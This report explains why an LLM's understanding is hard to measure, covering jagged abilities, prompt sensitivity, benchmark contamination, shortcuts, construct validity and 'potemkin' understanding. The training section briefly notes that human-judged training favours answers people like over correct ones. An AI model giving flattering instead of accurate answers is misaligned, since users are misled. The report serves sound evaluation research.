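# Why it is hard to measure how much a language model understands, and what the difficulty implies for deploying it

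## What it means to ask whether a language model understands

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Such models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and businesses use them to write software, summarise contracts and answer customers. People who give work to a model would like to know how much it understands, because a person who understands a subject can usually handle new questions about it as well as earlier ones. But they see only the model's answers and have to infer its understanding from them, which is less reliable than making the same inference about a human colleague.

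One example uses a well-known probability puzzle about Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, and who cared a great deal about social justice as a student. People must judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Many pick the longer description because it fits her. The right answer is that she is a bank teller, because two things can never be more probable together than either is alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) rewrote the puzzle to include its own answer. They state that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then ask whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. Given this version, OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, correctly explained the original puzzle,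 including the inequality, and wrongly concluded that Linda was more probably a bank teller.

The team made easy versions of 97 famous puzzles in this way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the hard originals and 62.9% of the easy versions. This gap overstates how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the puzzle-writers were told to keep revising each easy version until large models got it wrong.

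Models have come a long way since. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, was writing days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, and he found the results extraordinarily impressive. He still doubted that models beat all humans at every aspect of mathematics, since at their speed that would have produced a flood of results. Elementary slips have become rarer without disappearing. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models simple questions of the kind most people can answer. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when the scoring required consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants. (Here too the team favoured questions that had already tripped at least one model.)

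Language models have uneven abilities, which researchers call jaggedness. This matters to employers because hiring relies on people who can do hard tasks also being able to do easy ones. Nobody who hires an engineer with a doctorate checks whether she can read a dial. But the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that may summarise a long contract properly and misread an analogue gauge in a photograph of equipment. A firm that had tried the tool only on contracts would have no warning that it might misread gauges.

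### How a model produces an answer

Training comes first. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" ought to get a high probability and "grapes" almost none. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that the word that really came next would have scored higher. GPT-3, a model of 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. The training text runs to web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever else the developers can get. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.)

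Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, shows the same procedure on a small scale, using a puzzle in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He invented a language of 17 symbols. Each sentence starts with 16 symbols for the scrambled board, then lists the number of the tile moved at each step, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A model that learns to continue these sentences is choosing moves, though nobody has told it the rules. Bhatia proposes that if it can do this consistently for any scrambled board, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle.

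A model trained only to predict text is not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further on conversations and feedback. Workers choose the best of several responses to the same request, and developers use those choices to adjust the model. Developers also reward solutions that a program can check, such as computer code that passes its tests. Where people do the judging, training favours answers that people like, which are often but not always correct.

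The prompt is everything a model receives before it answers, including the user's question, attached documents, earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions a company has placed in front, usually out of the user's sight. Small changes to the prompt can reverse the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car must be there. Given only the question, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials. It was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding, but only 30% of the time when instead given facts about the user's car and where it was parked.

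*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the same question, suggests that testing a prompt in isolation may not predict how well it works inside a larger product. On its own, the reasoning instruction produced 100 correct answers out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies deploy, it produced none out of 20 and 6 out of 20. Both studies used a single question and few trials, so they show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

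The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a routine called sampling draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Each answer is therefore one draw from many possible answers. A model that answers some question correctly nine times in ten will probably look flawless to a person who asks once, but the chance of four correct answers in a row, if the draws are independent, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

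Most leading models now also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on earlier results but can also carry a mistake forward. In the Linda case, o1 wrote near the start that the question was a version of the classic problem, then gave the classic solution.

### Three questions that share a word

In 2022 Google dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had claimed that its dialogue model LaMDA was sentient. Whether a language model has inner experience is a real question, but it is separate from whether the model understands what it reads. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott separates the two by noting that hardly anyone thinks sorting words into nouns and verbs requires consciousness, and that comprehension can be studied the same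 way. The rest of this report does not address inner experience.

Another question is whether a language model forms some representation of the situation a text describes, as opposed to the text's wording. Psychologists who study reading call such a representation a situation model. A good answer would require examining the language model's internal workings as well as its output.

The remaining question is whether the model applies a concept correctly across many cases, including cases unlike those it has encountered. The answer can differ from the answer to the question about representation. A model might hold the right information internally but fail to use it, or it might handle a great many cases correctly without any such representation.

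Here, understanding means the ability to apply a concept correctly across the range of cases it covers, including unfamiliar ones. By that standard, o1's answer about Linda is evidence against understanding, however well it explained the rule, because the rule did not apply to the question. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a model may understand one concept but not a closely related one. A model can meet the standard whether or not it has conscious experience, and whatever mechanism it uses.

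### Competence and performance

No one can observe every case to which an ability extends. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can do maths. She picks a task that should draw on that ability, multiplying three-digit numbers, and calculates the share of 1,000 such problems the model gets right. This measures the model's performance on those problems, and concluding that it can do maths is an inference about its competence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks like hers, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models.

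The inference can fail by crediting a model with an ability it lacks. Another of the rewritten puzzles from Malek and colleagues concerns an island with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They plainly can, because if each purple one meets a yellow one, they all become maroon. The original puzzle has different numbers and the answer is no, which can be proved using a quantity that no meeting changes. On the easy version, o1 worked out that quantity, found that an all-maroon island was compatible with it, and answered yes. But compatibility only means that this argument doesn't rule the outcome out, not that some series of meetings leads to it. A marker who checked only the final answer would have given full credit.

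A test can also miss an ability that a model has. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions in which a practical request contains an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that distract from it by inviting calculation. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The models could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the surrounding task, so their failures don't by themselves show a lack of common sense. The team concludes that the models had the knowledge and the framing suppressed it. That may go too far, because the re-test concentrated on cases where a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, and it provides less evidence about cases where the problem never came up. The scores also depend on how the questions were selected, since the team kept those that made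 a strong model fail.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities depends on what is at stake. A clinic that credits a model with an ability it lacks may harm patients, whereas one that overlooks a real ability mostly misses a chance to save time. But when a laboratory is checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack, overlooking an ability is the more dangerous mistake.

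### Can behaviour settle it?

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and cannot tell which is which, we should grant that the machine thinks. People who hold this view point out that we also rely on behaviour when we credit one another with minds. Trott calls it the duck test (if it quacks like a duck, it probably is one) and leans towards it, largely because it keeps the question testable by experiment.

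It has been hard to find behaviour that only understanding could produce. Mitchell's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) recounts much of the history. In the 1960s people took Eliza, a simple program that played a psychotherapist, for an understanding listener. In 2012 three computer scientists proposed a stricter test, the Winograd schema, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, as in "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full" and "until it was empty". The winning program in a 2016 competition scored 58%, little better than guessing. By 2021 models had reached about 97% on one widely used set of schemas, roughly the human level, but researchers had found that many items could be answered from word associations. For example, a model that has learned how often "sports car" appears near "fast" can work out which vehicle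 overtook which without understanding traffic. A defender of the behavioural view can fairly reply that this discredits the test but not the principle of judging understanding by behaviour.

Others hold that no behaviour is enough for understanding unless the right mechanism produces it. John Searle argued in 1980 that a man who knows no Chinese could sit in a room, follow a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and pass out replies that a native speaker would accept, without understanding any of them. He claimed that a computer running a program is in the same position. Critics answered that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing.

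Ned Block's 1981 example bears more directly on testing. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a limited length and simply looks up the next line. It would pass Turing's test with no intelligence. The table would be too large to build, but Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle. His conclusion was narrower than Searle's, because he allowed that a program could be intelligent if it processed information in the right way.

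Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a version of the mechanism argument about language models in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Mitchell argued similarly in Quanta Magazine that understanding language requires understanding the world, which text alone cannot supply. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds instead that predicting words well enough forces a network to learn about the world that produced them, as Mitchell reports in The Yale Review. Many models now take in images too, so the objection about text alone applies to fewer of them, though the use of images does not settle what a model has learned. Trott objects to the sceptics' method, because if a language model cannot understand by definition, every test it passes becomes a bad test. Trott adds that Searle in particular never makes clear what mechanism he would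 accept.

Other researchers doubt that understanding is a single thing that a model either has or lacks. In a 2023 survey of the debate, Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer suggested that models may call for a concept of understanding different from the human kind, with different strengths and limits. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of human-centred bias in testing. Testers may overlook incidental obstacles that keep a model from showing what it can do, or dismiss its way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently. This does not excuse wrong answers, but it means that a strategy should be judged by how far it generalises.

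Mechanism also matters to someone deciding whether to use a model, because it affects how the model handles conversations it hasn't seen before. Block's machine responds perfectly to every conversation in its table but fails on any other. Someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has as much reason as Searle's followers to want tests that can't be passed with stored answers.

### From an answer to a decision

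In practice, claims about understanding usually appear as claims about what a product can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that ChatGPT is a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world. Mitchell objects in The Yale Review that such comparisons rest on benchmarks and not on extended assessment in real settings. A hospital that lets a model sort incoming patients because of such a claim is relying on a chain of inference that began with single answers to written cases.

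Someone marked those answers and added up the marks to get a score, which depends on the quality of the marking, the prompt, and how many times the testers sampled each answer. Someone then used the score to support a claim about diagnosis. That claim holds only if the test measures the ability it is named after, a property researchers call construct validity. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya reports the strict view of Yanai Elazar, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that a good result on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset. This view puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a larger claim, though taken literally it would make testing pointless, since the purpose of a test is to learn about cases outside it.

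The last step is from a claim about diagnostic ability to the hospital's own use of the model. Its patients may leave out the detail that decides the case or mention irrelevant ones, and its software will add a long prompt that the benchmark never used. Even if the claim were true, the hospital wouldn't know how often the model fails under those conditions, or whether a nurse would notice in time.

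## Right answers that come from memory or shortcuts

Even when a test is marked fairly, a high score may not reflect the ability the testers wanted to measure. The questions and their answers may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Or the model may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test but not in the real world. Either way, the model will probably do worse on new cases, such as a hospital's patients, than its score suggests.

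### Test questions in the training data

Contamination usually happens by accident. Developers gather training text from the web, where researchers publish their benchmarks, often with the answers. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data contained parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. Developers keep much of their training data secret, so outsiders often cannot check it for benchmark questions.

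Developers can search a model's training data for overlap with a test. They usually look for runs of identical words and discard any document that shares too many with a test question. This method can miss paraphrases and translations. Comparing texts by meaning will catch some of those, but developers must then decide how similar is too similar, and a strict limit would also discard ordinary textbook exercises on the same subject.

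Outsiders can instead test whether the model remembers the questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave models only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed about a quarter. Some of those may be good guesses, since four drugs for the same disease suggest a question about treating it. Each model correctly answered between 56% and 71% of the questions without being able to reconstruct them. Nananukul and Kejriwal infer that familiarity does not account for most of the score. That is plausible, but reconstruction is a demanding test of memory, because a student may recognise a question and remember its answer without being able to write the question out from its options.

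A more direct check is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They hired people to write similar problems without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem on which the answers disagreed. After further checks, 1,205 problems remained, which the team named GSM1k.

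The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder, so the team tested that. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so could not have been trained on it, did about equally well on both.

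Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old test tended to have larger gaps, as expected if they had partly memorised it. But a model that has memorised some of the test may also be able to solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k and still solved more than half of it. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

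In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik ran a similar test on five newer models, reported in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026). They used 50 questions from a published exam-preparation book and 50 that they had written themselves and never released. Accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower on the new questions, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the models got 97.7% of all answers right, and on a test that easy, memorising the published half would give a model hardly any advantage.

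Writing new tests is expensive, and a test stays new only while it stays private. Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies whose models they were testing and trust those companies not to train on them. A cheaper method is to use questions published after a model's training data ends. This rules out exact copies in the training data, but the new questions may closely resemble old ones, and each new model needs a later set.

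Questions from different dates may also differ in difficulty. Nananukul and Kejriwal included MedBullets, a set of clinical cases posted since April 2022, and every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA, an older set drawn from the US medical licensing exam. The gap may exist because the MedBullets cases are harder, rather than because the models had memorised MedQA, since the models reconstructed MedBullets questions about as often as questions from the other sets. April 2022 is also too early to guarantee that current models haven't trained on the MedBullets cases.

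### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI assembled in 2024 and that AI companies used for about 18 months to report progress. Each problem comes from a bug or request that programmers had already resolved in a public software project. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

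Contamination was part of the reason. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about each problem, varying the prompts over 15 turns, and used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models had memorized some of the problems. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and its fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the problem description. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many problems each model had memorized, so the audit shows that memorization could have raised the scores, but not by how much.

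The tests had faults too. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws. Since OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble solving, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set of 500. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of that set.

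Flawed tests lower the scores of competent programmers, but they also reward memory, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled edit_only, a setting that the tests required but the description left out. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If those 82 problems could not be passed without memorizing the fix, a model that had not memorized any of those fixes could score at most about 84%, and any higher score would be evidence of contamination.

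### Shortcuts

Shortcuts can raise scores even on questions that a model has never seen. The best-known early demonstration used inference tests, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that models were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule usually gives the right answer on standard tests, so for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) they wrote pairs for which it fails. "The judge was sued by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge sued the lawyer" but does not imply it. Models that had done well on the standard test usually answered yes to such pairs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites this work as evidence that models could often do well on benchmarks through statistical association.

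Testers can also look for shortcuts by removing information needed to answer a question. Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the Winograd pronoun questions, which no person could be expected to answer. Ananya reports that RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would score 20%. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, so it must have been getting clues from the original combination of options. It may have remembered the questions, or learned which of several similar diagnoses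 examiners tend to make the right one. With the images, the same replacement raised its score to 90.9%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out.

Sometimes the shortcut is as simple as always giving the commonest answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a study of June 2026, included questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular abnormality. <br>

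In the study, Mistral-Small-4 was still right without an image on 86% of the questions it had answered correctly with one. It did this by answering no almost every time, which is usually right when most of the abnormalities asked about are absent. But a hospital needs the model most when an abnormality is present. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions without an image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. That figure includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by choosing at random. In a more telling experiment, the team trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public practice questions for a chest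 X-ray benchmark. On the benchmark's separate test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model had come out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written.

Newer tests still have this problem. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters scored 53.75% from the questions and answer options alone. MedGemma 27B, a larger model specialised in medicine, scored only 48.0% with the images included, and the best open model listed there scored 68.0% with them. *MedQA-MM* used different questions from those in the study by Gu and colleagues, so its results cannot show whether models now rely on such shortcuts less than in 2025.

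### Altering the questions

Removing information shows that a shortcut exists, but a model might use the shortcut only when it has nothing better. To test whether the model depends on it, testers alter existing questions. They decide what should determine each answer, leave that unchanged, and change something that shouldn't matter, such as a name. After checking that the answer key is still correct, they give the model both versions under the same conditions and compare the scores. A model that has the ability being tested should do about equally well on both.

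*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, keeping the numbers in a similar range so that the arithmetic would be no harder. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop for GPT-4o was negligible.

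The team also stressed how much scores varied between altered sets. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But each set had only 100 problems. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each one, its score will vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets could easily differ by 12. The spread does show a weakness, because the model solves some versions of a problem and fails others, but the spread adds little to what the average shows.

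In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and they suggest that models copy steps from their training data rather than reason logically. A schoolchild who has learned that every number in a word problem is there for a reason might make the same mistake. That convention probably doesn't fully explain the models' errors, though, because Llama 3 8B did no better after seeing eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant remark.

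Altered questions can also show how much contamination affects a model's score. *DCR* (2025) estimates each model's contamination risk and reduces its score in proportion. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% on GSM8K with an estimated risk of 36.1%, so its adjusted score was 38.0%. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), however, changing the numbers in GSM8K problems changed the same model's rate of logical errors by only about 1%. The rate changed by 6% for Gemma 2 2B, and two other small models did slightly better on the altered problems. An adjustment based only on exposure to the test questions probably understates what Qwen can do.

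The drops were larger in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. The two models that lost least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the two designed to reason at length before answering. That suggests newer models might lose less, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models.

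The nearest equivalent is a September 2026 experiment in which Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all the options. Mean accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. Removing every option changes the test much more than replacing one, because producing the name of a disease is harder than recognising it in a list, and some questions may have several reasonable answers without the list. The result shows that exam scores overstate how well current models answer open questions, but not whether the drop that Bedi and colleagues measured has shrunk.

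### What a lower score proves

An alteration meant to be harmless may make a question harder or ambiguous. If "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option, a test-taker can no longer just pick the option that looks best, but must reject every other option, including any that a doctor might accept as second best. Bedi and colleagues altered 100 questions and left 32 of them out of the final test. Gu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with an experiment in which they swapped the image to make a previously wrong option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% on those 40 questions, but some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

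People also do worse on some altered questions. Ananya describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100. It did far better at ordinary addition, but so would most people, and that wouldn't show that they can't add. A drop in a model's score is therefore better evidence that it lacks understanding if people's scores don't drop too. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and found that people did no worse on the new problems. Bedi and colleagues didn't test doctors, so we don't know how much worse doctors would do on the altered questions that lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 9 points. The comparison with people matters less to a hospital, because a model that fails on unusual cases will make mistakes whether or not people find those cases difficult.

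Relying on memory is not always a fault. A doctor who remembers which drugs interact can use that knowledge with many patients, whereas remembering that the answer to an exam question is C helps with none. A model can also do badly on a test because it lacks facts, even if it could use them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations. He corrected more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators and found that GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 95% to 97% once it had the specification for each calculation. Much of the benchmark's difficulty had come from its bugs and from having to remember formulas, which a clinic could supply.

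## Why exams made for people can mislead when given to models

A model's exam score can mislead even if the model has never seen the questions and has used no shortcuts. Examiners write exams for people, so they don't test abilities they can safely assume in anyone who answers the other questions correctly. For example, the written part of a driving test does not check whether the candidate can tell a cyclist from a lamp post. Nobody knows in advance which of these assumptions hold for a language model.

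### What a valid test needs

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because they wanted to test qualities, such as personality, that no one can observe directly. It has several parts, which an exam in medical diagnosis can illustrate:

- Content validity means that the questions cover every important part of the ability. An exam without any questions about children would lack it.
- Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other tests of the same ability. Students who do well on written cases should also do well with actors playing patients.
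- Discriminant validity means that the scores do not simply follow those on tests of something else. If the fastest readers always came top, the exam might be measuring reading speed.
- Criterion validity means that the scores match an outcome outside the test, such as how often the students' later diagnoses prove correct.

A benchmark often covers less than its name suggests. WinoGrande, a set of more than 43,000 questions, is supposed to test common sense. Ananya reports that it actually tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, while common sense also includes comparing quantities and understanding social situations.

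Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for problems of this kind. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then sorted those by hand and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark they kept.

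Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also cover only what the papers reported, and a benchmark may measure its subject well even if nobody has published the evidence.

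At least 27% of the benchmarks included questions that developers chose because they were easy to obtain, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

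Small numbers are usually enough to test whether a person can multiply, because someone who can multiply 47 by 86 on paper can use the same method on longer numbers. Ananya reports that Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her team gave multiplication problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models made no mistakes with one- and two-digit numbers, but got hardly any answers right with four- and five-digit numbers. These models are old, but the results show that a sample of questions adequate for testing people can be inadequate for testing a model.

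### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of this difference. A teacher can't ask a student about every possible haiku, but a good definition and a few correct examples usually convince the teacher that the student understands. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, each of which produces its own consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku.

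They put the argument formally. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that labels each text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains the interpretations that people can have, and every member except f\* is a human misunderstanding. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, if f belongs to F_h and agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\*, so a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept.

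Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three lines with 17 syllables in total will do. A teacher shows a student a 5-7-5 poem and a 6-6-5 poem and asks whether each is a haiku. These two questions form a keystone, because a student who accepts the 5-7-5 poem cannot think the pattern is 5-8-5, and one who rejects the 6-6-5 poem cannot think any 17 syllables will do.

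A model might get both questions right and still make other mistakes, such as miscounting the syllables whenever a poem contains a hyphen. No person misunderstands haiku in that way, so no teacher would think to test for it. When a model passes the keystone but gets another case wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues call that case a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

Keystones are valid tests for models when F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals F_h, or at least contains nothing outside it. Otherwise, a high exam score still predicts a high score on further questions of the same kind, but it is not a sound basis for predicting performance on other tasks, which is usually the purpose of the exam.

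In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in the scheme, it used words that did not rhyme, though it seemed to recognise this when asked about them. A person who could explain the scheme and notice the missing rhyme would have chosen another word.

### Measuring how often models fail to apply what they can define

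To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues selected 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined each concept, and the team marked the definitions, treating a correct one as the keystone.

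The models then had to use the concepts. In the classification task, they decided whether something was an example of a concept, such as whether two words formed a slant rhyme. In the generation task, they produced examples that met given requirements, such as a game in which a certain player has a strictly dominant strategy (one that beats every alternative whatever the other players do). In the editing task, they changed or completed an example, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training cutoff. For psychology, the team took 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label them.

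The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. After a correct definition, the reported failure rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would mean chance performance, because a model could get half of those yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, a lower raw error rate than on the other two tasks.

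Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, failing 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL did worst, at 62%. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven designed to reason at length before answering, did slightly better than the others at classification. But it failed 52% of the editing tasks, tying with Qwen2-VL for the worst result.

A model might fail to apply a definition because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has several conflicting ideas. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether that text was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases, which the paper doubles and reports as a score of 0.22. The rate was above 30% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers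 attribute these failures to apply a definition, which they call potemkins, to conflicting ideas. That explanation fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but still failed half of the editing tasks.

They also devised a procedure that needs no human markers. A model answers a question from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and marks its own answers. The researchers also have it write and mark slightly wrong answers, to check that it doesn't approve everything. Each mark that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

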